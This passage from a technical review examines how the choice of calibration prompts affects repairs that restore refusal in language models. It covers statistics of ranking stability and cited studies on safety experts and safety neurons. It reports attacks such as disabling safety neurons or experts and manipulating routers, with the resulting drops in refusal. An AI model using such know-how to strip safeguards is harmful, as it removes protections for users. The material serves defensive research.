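The first part reflects differences between prompts, and the second reflects chance in the answers to a given prompt. Suppose one prompt in five gets a harmful answer half the time and the others never do. The overall rate is 10%, and the two parts are 0.04 and 0.05. Averaging five answers to each prompt cuts the second part to 0.01, which lowers the standard error of the rate on 200 prompts from 2.1 percentage points to 1.6.

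Testing on more prompts doesn't average out judge error. If a judge correctly flags 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones, a true rate of harmful answers of 10% will be measured as 11.7% on average. Using the same judge for every repair removes much of this error from comparisons, though not if the repairs lead the model to word its refusals differently and the judge handles one wording better than another.

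The choice of scoring rule can change a result more than the effect an engineer is trying to measure. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports that a different rule for extracting the final answer raised a model's accuracy on school mathematics from 23.2% to 56.6%, even though the model's text was unchanged. Safety results can also vary widely between benchmarks. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical data and measured a refusal rate of 79.5% on HarmBench and 22.1% on AdvBench. Both the prompts and the judges can differ between benchmarks, so the gap can't be attributed to either alone.

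### An experiment that isolates the draw

To measure the effect of the calibration draw, an engineer would draw several separate calibration sets of the same size from one large pool and use each to repair a fresh copy of the same damaged model. Every repaired model would answer the same test prompts with the same decoding settings, and the same judge would score the answers. The engineer would keep the result for each prompt as well as the totals.

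Let $Y_{dk}$ be 1 if the model repaired with draw d gives a harmful answer to prompt k, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$Y_{dk}=\mu+a_d+b_k+e_{dk}$$

where μ is the overall rate, $a_d$ is the effect of the draw on safety in general, and $b_k$ reflects how readily prompt k obtains a harmful answer from all the models. The last term, $e_{dk}$, covers cases where a particular draw happens to help or hurt on a particular prompt. Since every model faces the same prompts, $b_k$ cancels when the engineer compares them. The variance of the measured rates across draws is

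$$\sigma_a^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

Suppose any two of the repaired models disagree on about 6% of 200 test prompts. Then $\sigma_e^2$ is about 0.03, and the second term alone gives the measured rates a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The rates would vary by that much even if all the repairs were equally safe over a very large set of prompts. If the observed standard deviation were 3 points, the standard deviation due to real differences between draws would be about 2.7 points.

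A handful of calibration draws gives only a rough estimate of how much the repaired model's safety varies. If the rates across draws roughly follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed value with five draws, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten.

Many repairs retrain the selected components, which adds randomness, so the engineer should also repeat the repair several times with the same calibration set and different training seeds. If the calibration examples also serve as training data, a new draw changes both the ranking and the training. Redrawing only the prompts used for scoring, while keeping the training examples fixed, would isolate the effect of the ranking. Recording how much the selected sets of components overlap would then show whether repairs that share fewer components also differ more in safety.

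### Repairs made with different examples

Li and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair*, come closest to this design. They varied the examples used for a repair and measured how the repaired models behaved. Their target was toxic language rather than lost refusals, and they used four older models with between 0.8 and 2.8 billion parameters. They repaired each model with the full set of examples, then with half of it, chosen in one of five ways:

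- Random sampling.
- K-Center, which spreads the choices widely across meanings.
- GraNd, which takes the examples with the largest gradients.
- CCS, which mixes levels of difficulty.
- SAPS, their own method, which groups examples by meaning and takes those furthest from the centre of each group.

Of their five repair methods, IRepair most resembles the ranked repairs. It uses gradients to find the layers most responsible for the unwanted behaviour and retrains only those. A variant adds a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on unrelated text. In GPT-2 XL, this variant lowered the toxicity score from 44.8 to 10.5 with all the examples, with a standard deviation of 2.2 across runs. With a random half of the examples, the score fell only to 31.7, and the standard deviation was 15.6.

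This looks like strong evidence that the draw matters, but the runs also differed in their training seeds. The SAPS results help separate the two explanations. SAPS always takes the outermost examples in each group, so it should choose the same half every time unless its grouping step varies. If the choice of examples caused most of the spread, SAPS should have given much steadier results than random sampling.

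| Model | Toxicity score, random half | Toxicity score, SAPS half |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 22.6 ± 10.8 | 19.6 ± 11.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 31.7 ± 15.6 | 17.4 ± 11.5 |
| GPT-Neo | 27.3 ± 16.3 | 22.6 ± 17.2 |
| Pythia | 21.6 ± 14.8 | 20.2 ± 16.7 |

In three of the four models, the SAPS results varied more than the random ones, so most of the spread probably comes from training. Li and Wang don't state how many runs each figure covers. Their average repair times are all multiples of 0.2 seconds, which would fit five runs timed in whole seconds. With so few runs, the standard deviations would be rough estimates, and the test used only 50 prompts.

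The choice of examples can also affect a repair that uses no ranking. Continued training of all of GPT-2 XL's weights gave an average toxicity score of 10.8 with the K-Center half and 27.7 with the CCS half. Direct preference optimization, which also updates every weight, varied much less but was also much less effective, with averages between 36 and 41 for every way of choosing the half.

Li and Wang also varied the number of examples, using SAPS to choose them. With 10% of the examples, the IRepair variant gave GPT-2 XL none of the improvement it had achieved with the full set. With 50% it gave 80% of that improvement, and with 90% it gave 68%. The failure at 10% is too large to dismiss as noise, but the smaller set also meant less training. The fall between 50% and 90% is about 4 points of toxicity, well within the variation between runs.

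Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, report better stability for a method called MoRAS, which makes models that read images and text more likely to refuse harmful requests. They calibrated it on a random subset of another method's calibration set, and found consistent results when they used the full set or drew on other datasets. MoRAS doesn't rank components, though. It compares the opening of the model's answer with typical refusals to obtain a similarity score S, then converts the score into a risk between 0 and 1:

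$$r=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(S-S_b)}}$$

Here α sets how steeply the risk rises, and $S_b$ is the average similarity over the calibration set. The method then pushes the model's activations towards refusal in proportion to the risk. A different calibration subset would change $S_b$, and therefore the risk, only slightly. One average is much easier to estimate than the order of thousands of components, and because the response is gradual, there is no cutoff for a borderline component to cross. The result from Park and colleagues is good evidence that small calibration sets can work for that kind of method, but it provides little evidence about repairs that rank components.

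Other comparisons of repair methods do not vary the draw. Seth and colleagues ran each repair once with a fixed seed, and the models always generated the most probable token. Three of their methods for editing a finished model had average refusal rates within 0.003 of one another across eight combinations of model and training data, and they sensibly decline to rank the three. Their library, SafeTune, includes Q-resafe, but they report no result for it in the comparison. Chen and colleagues varied the number of harmful examples in their tests of Q-resafe but did not compare several draws of the same size.

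### Redrawing the calibration set and measuring accuracy

The best-controlled evidence on redrawing the calibration sample concerns accuracy rather than safety. Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ, two common methods for quantizing a model to 4 bits, which both use sample text to decide how to round the weights. For each of five random seeds, Singh drew 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web text, and gave both methods the same passages. Singh tested the quantized models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

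In the table, the gap is the difference between the two methods' average accuracies over the five draws. Each range is the difference between a method's best and worst draw, in percentage points.

| Model | Test | Gap | GPTQ range | AWQ range | Did the better method change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 1.2 | 4.1 | 1.8 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 9.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | no |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 3.1 | 6.4 | 2.9 | no |
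| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 1.8 | 1.1 | 3.4 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 4.8 | 3.5 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 1.7 | 4.0 | 2.5 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | yes |

The better method changed with the draw in five of the eight comparisons, and the rule Singh had set in advance for judging the experiment required only three. However, a comparison counts as reversed if even one of the five draws favours the other method, so the result doesn't mean that a single draw would pick the wrong method five times in eight. Averaging over the five draws made the ranking more stable. When Singh resampled both the draws and the test questions, the order of the averages reversed less than 5% of the time in six of the eight comparisons.

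The MMLU results are more convincing than those for GSM8K. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the choice of questions adds very little error, and the standard deviation across calibration draws was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the questions. On GSM8K the two were similar. A safety test with 200 prompts is smaller than either benchmark, so its sampling error could easily hide an effect of the calibration draw.

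GPTQ's accuracy on MMLU also varied more than AWQ's in all four models. In the earlier comparison, SparseGPT, which uses calibration data to adjust the weights, was similarly more sensitive than Wanda. Adjusting the weights this way might also explain GPTQ's greater variation, but Singh did not test this.

### The dispute over calibration data

Singh's experiment bears on an earlier disagreement about whether calibration data matters much. Williams and Aletras (2024), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, tested several compression methods with different calibration data and found what they call substantial variations in performance. Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, found that newer models are much less sensitive to the choice of data. Singh reports that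 accuracy barely changed even when Paglieri and colleagues calibrated on random punctuation and spaces.

Paglieri and colleagues also object that most of the differences in Williams and Aletras's earlier paper lie within two standard deviations of one another. Some of its results do look very stable. Williams and Aletras quantized LLaMA-13B with GPTQ, using ten calibration sets from each of five text collections. Average accuracy over ten tasks was between 66.0% and 66.2% for every collection, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points across the ten sets. Accuracy on single tasks varied more, with a standard deviation between 1.5 and 2.0 points on RTE, which tests whether one statement follows from another.

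Singh argues that both sides can be right because they measured how much one method's accuracy changes, while someone choosing between methods needs to know whether their ranking is stable. If two methods differ by half a point, a one-point change in either can reverse their ranking. The two earlier papers also changed the source or type of text, whereas Singh redrew the sample from the same source.

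This explains how a small effect on accuracy can greatly change a ranking of methods, but it doesn't fully settle the dispute. In Singh's own experiment, GPTQ's accuracy on MMLU varied by 4 points or more in three of the four models, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that modern models are almost immune to the choice of calibration data.

The argument about close comparisons should also apply to safety repairs. Papers often rank repair methods by differences of one or two points in attack success rate, using one calibration set per method. Models with similar overall scores can also behave very differently. In Singh's closest comparison, GPTQ and AWQ differed by 0.6 points on average, but only one of them solved the problem on 17.7% of the test. Two repaired models with the same attack success rate could also answer different harmful requests.

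Singh also gives a formula for the number of test items needed to show that two models are equivalent to within a chosen margin m:

$$n=\left(\frac{2.49\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

where $p_d$ is the share of items on which one model succeeds and the other fails. The constant allows a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the models equivalent and an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if they really are equal. If two repaired models disagreed on 6% of harmful prompts, an engineer would need about 930 prompts to show that their attack success rates were within 2 points of each other. With 200 prompts, the tightest margin that meets the same standard is 4.3 points.

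## Making rankings more stable, and deciding how many examples are enough

An engineer can make a ranking more reliable without collecting more prompts. One way is to repeat the selection many times on different subsets of the existing prompts and keep only the components that recur.

### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced this approach, called stability selection, in 2010 for statistical problems with many candidate variables. According to the documentation of the statistics package skein, the procedure normally draws half the data at random without replacement, runs the selection on that half, and repeats. It keeps the variables whose selection frequency exceeds a threshold. For a safety repair, an engineer might draw 100 random halves of the calibration set, rank the components on each, and keep those that rank high enough to be selected in at least 90 of them.

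If each score is an average over n prompts with variance σ², the average over a random half varies around the full average with variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{2}{n}-\frac{1}{n}\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

This is the square of the full average's standard error. If the cut barely moves, a component therefore passes the 90% threshold only when its score is at least 1.28 standard errors above the cut. Components with erratic scores need a higher average to pass. A head whose high average comes from a few extreme prompts may drop out, while one with a slightly lower but steadier score stays.

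Meinshausen and Bühlmann also proved a limit on the expected number of irrelevant components, V, in the final set:

$$\mathbb{E}[V]\le\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)N}$$

Here N is the number of components, q is the average number selected from each half, and π is the threshold, which must be above one half. The proof assumes that irrelevant components are all equally likely to be selected and that the method does no worse than guessing. For 1,024 attention heads, 50 selections per half and a 90% threshold, the limit is about 3 irrelevant heads. The limit is much weaker for broad repairs. For a method that selects 60% of the components, the limit at the same threshold is 75% of q.

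Like the bootstrap, stability selection takes little compute when the engineer can store a score for each prompt. A method that trains a probe has to train a new one for every half. The rule also drops borderline components that may be useful. In NeST, for example, a looser threshold made the repaired models safer.

Stability selection would also keep most of the general-purpose components that Li, Su and colleagues identified consistently across calibration sets, so the engineer would still have to subtract them.

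### SAFEx: experts that recur in every subset

*SAFEx* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 such layers with 128 experts each, 6,144 in total, and uses eight experts per layer for each token.

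Lai and colleagues collected plain harmful requests, jailbreak versions of the same requests, and harmless requests. From each group they draw K subsets without replacement, and for each subset X they calculate how often the router uses expert e:

$$p(e\mid X)=\frac{\text{tokens in } X \text{ routed to } e}{\text{all tokens in } X}$$

The method keeps only the experts that are among the N most used in all K subsets. Experts that pass this test for plain harmful requests but not for jailbreaks form the "safety control" group, on the reasoning that jailbreaks work by avoiding them.

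The first version of the paper gives no values for K, N or the size of the subsets, although the result depends on all three. As with Zhao and colleagues' rule for neurons, the test becomes stricter as K increases. Larger subsets make its results more stable, because it becomes more certain whether each expert falls above or below the cutoff.

Under the unanimous rule, an expert can survive the subtraction and count as a safety control expert purely by luck. Suppose an expert has a 95% chance of making the list in any one subset, independently of the others, for plain requests and jailbreaks alike. With 10 subsets per group, there is a 24% chance that it passes for plain requests and fails for jailbreaks, and so is counted as a safety control expert.

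Disabling the selected experts lowered refusal by about 20 percentage points in all four models:

| Model | Experts disabled | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| deepseek-moe-16b-chat | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

Lai and colleagues also ran Qwen3-30B-A3B through what appears to be the same procedure without the stability step. This version selected 15 experts, and disabling them lowered refusal by only 7.0 points, compared with 22.0 points for the 12 stable experts. The result suggests that a steadier selection can find components that matter more for safety, but the comparison covers only one selection of each kind on one model. They did not disable random experts as a control in this test, so some of the drop in refusal could come from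 general damage to the model.

A later version of *SAFEx* improved refusal of adversarial prompts by training small updates to selected experts and merging those updates into the model. Such a repair may need more experts than a unanimous rule selects. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that repairing too few experts left models unsafe, while repairing too many harmed general ability and made models refuse harmless requests. Repairing about 10–15% of the experts in each layer worked best. The 12 experts that *SAFEx* identified in Qwen3-30B-A3B are 0.2% of the model's total, though the two studies score experts differently.

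Neither stability selection nor the bootstrap can correct for a calibration set that contains the wrong kind of examples. In Lai and colleagues' data, the most used experts changed noticeably when jailbreaks replaced plain requests, so a list of experts could be stable across many subsets of plain requests and still not hold for jailbreaks.

### Combining scores and prompts differently

An engineer with several calibration sets could average each component's scores across them. For SNIP and any other score that is itself an average, this is the same as pooling the prompts, so five sets of 100 produce the same ranking as one set of 500. Averaging helps more with scores that also depend on randomness in training, such as NeST's probe weights, because using several seeds reduces that noise.

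Averaging ranks instead of scores limits the influence of extreme values. If head A scores 0.9 on one set and 0.1 on four others, while head B scores 0.2 on all five, A has the higher average score but B ranks higher on four of the five sets. Rank averaging would put B first, which is an improvement if the 0.9 is a fluke but a mistake if that set contained an important kind of attack.

Ranking larger units, such as whole heads instead of weights, averages out some of the noise in the smaller ones. If a unit contains m weights whose errors have variance σ² and correlation r, the error in their average has variance

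$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\big(1+(m-1)r\big)}{m}$$

With r = 0.1, averaging over even a very large unit leaves about 32% of a single weight's standard error. Averaging also narrows the true gaps between units that mix important and unimportant weights. Repairing larger units changes more of the model, as when Li, Yi and colleagues restored whole heads without a clear gain in safety.

Balancing the set across types of prompt partly addresses the shift problem, if the engineer knows which types to include. It also prevents a random draw from including too many prompts of one type. The types need not have equal numbers. In Huang, Chen and colleagues' measurements, the standard deviation for single prompts was 0.147 for jailbreaks and 0.062 for plain harmful requests. If each type made up half of the requests in deployment, the most precise split of 128 prompts would be about 90 jailbreaks and 38 plain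 requests, with each type's average weighted equally. This would lower the variance by 14% compared with an even split.

An average over types can still hide a component that matters for only one of them. The engineer could instead rank each component by its worst or best type, and the choice can reverse the order, as with these three invented heads:

| Head | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Average | Lowest | Highest |
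|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Ranking by the lowest score favours heads that help with every type, so B comes first and C last. Ranking by the highest score puts C first and B last, which would suit an engineer worried about disguised requests that only C can stop. Both rules are noisier than ranking by the average. With 128 prompts divided among four types, each type's score has twice the standard error of the overall score, and the highest of four noisy scores tends to overstate a head's true best score.

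### Ranking again during training

A ranking can also go out of date. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) protects a model during fine-tuning by training it to refuse harmful requests while its main safety neurons are switched off, which spreads refusal over more neurons. It finds the main safety neurons by training a linear classifier for each layer on 750 harmful and 750 harmless prompts and taking the 5% of neurons with the largest weights. It repeats the selection every 200 training steps because the neurons that matter change as refusal spreads.

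They varied the interval while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a sentiment task. NeuroStrike, the strongest of their six attacks, finds and disables safety neurons in the finished model. The other five are jailbreaks.

| Steps between rankings | Attack success, NeuroStrike | Attack success, best jailbreak | Task accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 1% | 88% | 2,628 s |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 90% | 1,427 s |
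| 200 | 4% | 1% | 93% | 829 s |
| 400 | 10% | 5% | 93% | 673 s |
| 800 | 26% | 17% | 93% | 619 s |

These results are good evidence that an old ranking can weaken a defence. Gao and colleagues also tried a fixed selection, and NeuroStrike's success rate rose from 4% to 29%. That test is less clear, because they took the fixed selection from another method, which scores neurons differently. (It is also called SafeNeuron but is not the method of Zhao and colleagues.)

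Repeating the ranking with the same prompts doesn't reduce sampling error. Gao and colleagues varied the number of prompts. NeuroStrike succeeded 9% of the time with 500 prompts of each kind, 4% with 750, 5% with 1,250 and 1% with 2,500, while task accuracy fell from 92% to 89%. The harmful prompts also serve as training examples for refusal, so a better ranking may not have contributed to the improvement.

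Selecting more neurons is another way to allow for ranking errors. When Gao and colleagues raised the share of neurons selected from 1% to 10%, the NeuroStrike attack's success rate fell from 10% to 1%, and task accuracy dropped by only one point. At 25%, the attack never succeeded, but task accuracy fell to 84%.

Defences that spread safety widely should also depend less on an exact ranking. *MESA* spreads safety widely in mixture-of-experts models. An attack that manipulates the router of a DeepSeek model succeeded 15.4% of the time against SAFEx and never against MESA.

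### What compression research found about calibration data

Researchers who prune and quantize models have studied the choice of calibration data in more detail. In *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, He, Yin and colleagues (2025) compressed two models with four methods, using 16 to 256 text samples. Most abilities improved little beyond 64 to 128 samples.

Programming was an exception. Qwen2.5-7B's score after GPTQ fell from 57.7% with 16 samples to 34.0% with 128. LLaMA3-8B's score after AWQ fell from 46.4% to 38.7%, which seems inconsistent with He and colleagues' statement that AWQ is consistent across all abilities even with 16 samples. They suggest that larger sets may bring in unsuitable examples, but their results don't rule out chance differences in which samples were drawn.

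The kind of text mattered too. Ji, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Beware of Calibration Data for Pruning Large Language Models* that pruned models did better when the calibration text resembled their training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so the researchers had the model write its own calibration text. In He and colleagues' tests, model-written text beat random passages from WikiText on every measure, for both models and all four compression methods.

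He and colleagues also found that calibrating on mathematics questions raised mathematics scores by an average of 5.9 points after quantization and 4.4 after pruning, though the models became worse at predicting ordinary text. Their method, COLA, groups candidate samples by the activations they produce and takes the most central sample from each group. It gave the best result in all 32 of their general comparisons, usually by a small margin. Singh found differences of 1 to 6 points between random draws of the same kind of text, so a single gain of one or two points would be weak evidence, but 32 wins out of 32 are hard to attribute to chance.

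In *Frequency Matters*, Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026) choose text by vocabulary alone. Their method, ZipCal, repeatedly adds the sample with the most words not yet in the set. It beat random sampling in 24 of 33 comparisons, with average gains of 0.6 to 0.9 points. It took about 11 seconds, compared with 40 minutes for COLA.

They disagree with He and colleagues about matching the calibration data to the task. In their tests, data from the matching subject often wasn't the best choice, and models sometimes did better on Spanish questions after calibration on Chinese text. They removed only a quarter of the weights when pruning, compared with half in He and colleagues' tests, which leaves less damage for better data to prevent. But both groups also used 4-bit GPTQ, so the lighter pruning can't be the whole explanation.

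Monaco and colleagues recommend combining several subjects in one set. Their largest gain from this over COLA was 2.0 points, averaged over 11 tasks, but it falls to 0.8 points when one task is excluded. On that task, the pruned model scored 76.4% and the original only 62.3%, and so large an increase after pruning looks like an error.

These studies measured general ability, not safety, so their figure of 64 to 128 samples is weak evidence of how many harmful prompts a repair needs. In He and colleagues' standard setting, each sample is a passage of 2,048 tokens, so a set of 128 has about 262,000 tokens. A set of 128 one-sentence requests, each with a refusal of 100 tokens, has about 15,000. Pruning can also tolerate many errors in the order of unimportant weights, while a narrow repair depends on the top of the ranking being correct.

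The advice on diversity probably carries over better, since it would stop an engineer from filling the set with rewordings of the same request. But choosing the most central prompt in each group could leave out unusual attacks.

### Working out how many prompts to use

An engineer can estimate the number of prompts needed from a small pilot:

1. Score every component on about 100 prompts and keep the separate scores.
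2. Rank the components on half of the prompts. Use the other half to estimate the gap Δ between components just above and just below the cut, and the standard deviation s of their difference from prompt to prompt.
3. Choose an acceptable chance of a swap and solve the swap formula for n.
4. Collect that many prompts, rank the components again, and bootstrap the selected set.
5. If the repair decision still changes between resamples, enlarge the set and repeat step 4.

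Solving the formula gives

$$n=\left(\frac{z\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a swap. If Δ/s is 0.1, n is about 271.

| Δ/s | 10% chance of a swap | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42 | 68 | 136 |
| 0.1 | 165 | 271 | 542 |
| 0.05 | 657 | 1,083 | 2,165 |

The engineer has to decide which gap is worth resolving. The components in 50th and 51st place may have almost identical true scores, in which case no practical number of prompts will order them reliably. It makes more sense to compare, say, the average score of places 41 to 50 with that of places 51 to 60, and accept some swaps between closer neighbours. Ranking the components on one half of the prompts and measuring the gap on the other keeps overstated top scores from making the gap look too wide.

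The 5% swap probability applies to one pair. With 20 pairs at that gap, the engineer would see one swap on average. To have at least a 95% chance of ordering all 20 correctly, each pair needs a swap probability of 0.25%, which raises the required n from 271 to 788.

Near-duplicate prompts also raise the number of examples needed. In the earlier example with four wordings of each request, it would take about 920 prompts to match 271 independent ones.

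The pilot gives only a rough estimate. With 50 prompts in the second half, the estimate of Δ/s for a single pair has a standard error of 0.14, larger than the 0.1 in the example. Averaging over several pairs reduces this error, but the pairs share the same prompts, so their errors are correlated. The procedure therefore also checks the selected set.

What counts as a changed decision depends on the repair. In Xu and colleagues' protocol for the key-value cache, the engineer adds prompts when the bootstrap interval crosses a threshold between two remedies. For a repair that selects components, some change in the list is almost inevitable and may not matter. To check whether it does, the engineer can make two repairs, one with the borderline components and one without, and compare their safety on prompts not used for the ranking. If the two are equally safe to within an acceptable margin, the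 engineer has little reason to rank the components more precisely.

If an engineer checks after every enlargement of the calibration set and stops at the first agreement, that agreement will sometimes be due to chance. A fresh calibration set of the same size gives a better final check than more resamples of the old one. If the decision is still changing when the prompts or computing budget run out, a broader selection is safer than trusting the last ranking, as long as it preserves the model's utility. The engineer also needs to test the repaired model on kinds of attack that were missing from the calibration set.

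### What a repair paper should report

Readers can judge the stability of a ranking only if the paper gives them enough to work with. The most useful details are:

- The number of distinct requests in the calibration set, their sources and types, and how many are rewordings of one another.
- How the researchers drew the prompts, including any random seed.
- The scoring rule, the cutoffs and the number of components selected. For stability selection, this includes the number and size of the subsets and the retention rule.
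- The gap and the spread of scores near the cut.
- The average pairwise IoU over at least five separate draws, at the cutoff the repair uses and after any utility subtraction, alongside the value expected by chance.
- The safety and utility of a model repaired from each draw, with the results for each test prompt.
- The result of repairing the same number of random components.
- Attack success rates for each type of prompt, including types absent from the calibration set.

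Repairing a large model several times may take too much compute. Publishing the list of selected components and, where storage allows, their scores on each prompt would at least let other researchers check the ranking without rerunning the model.
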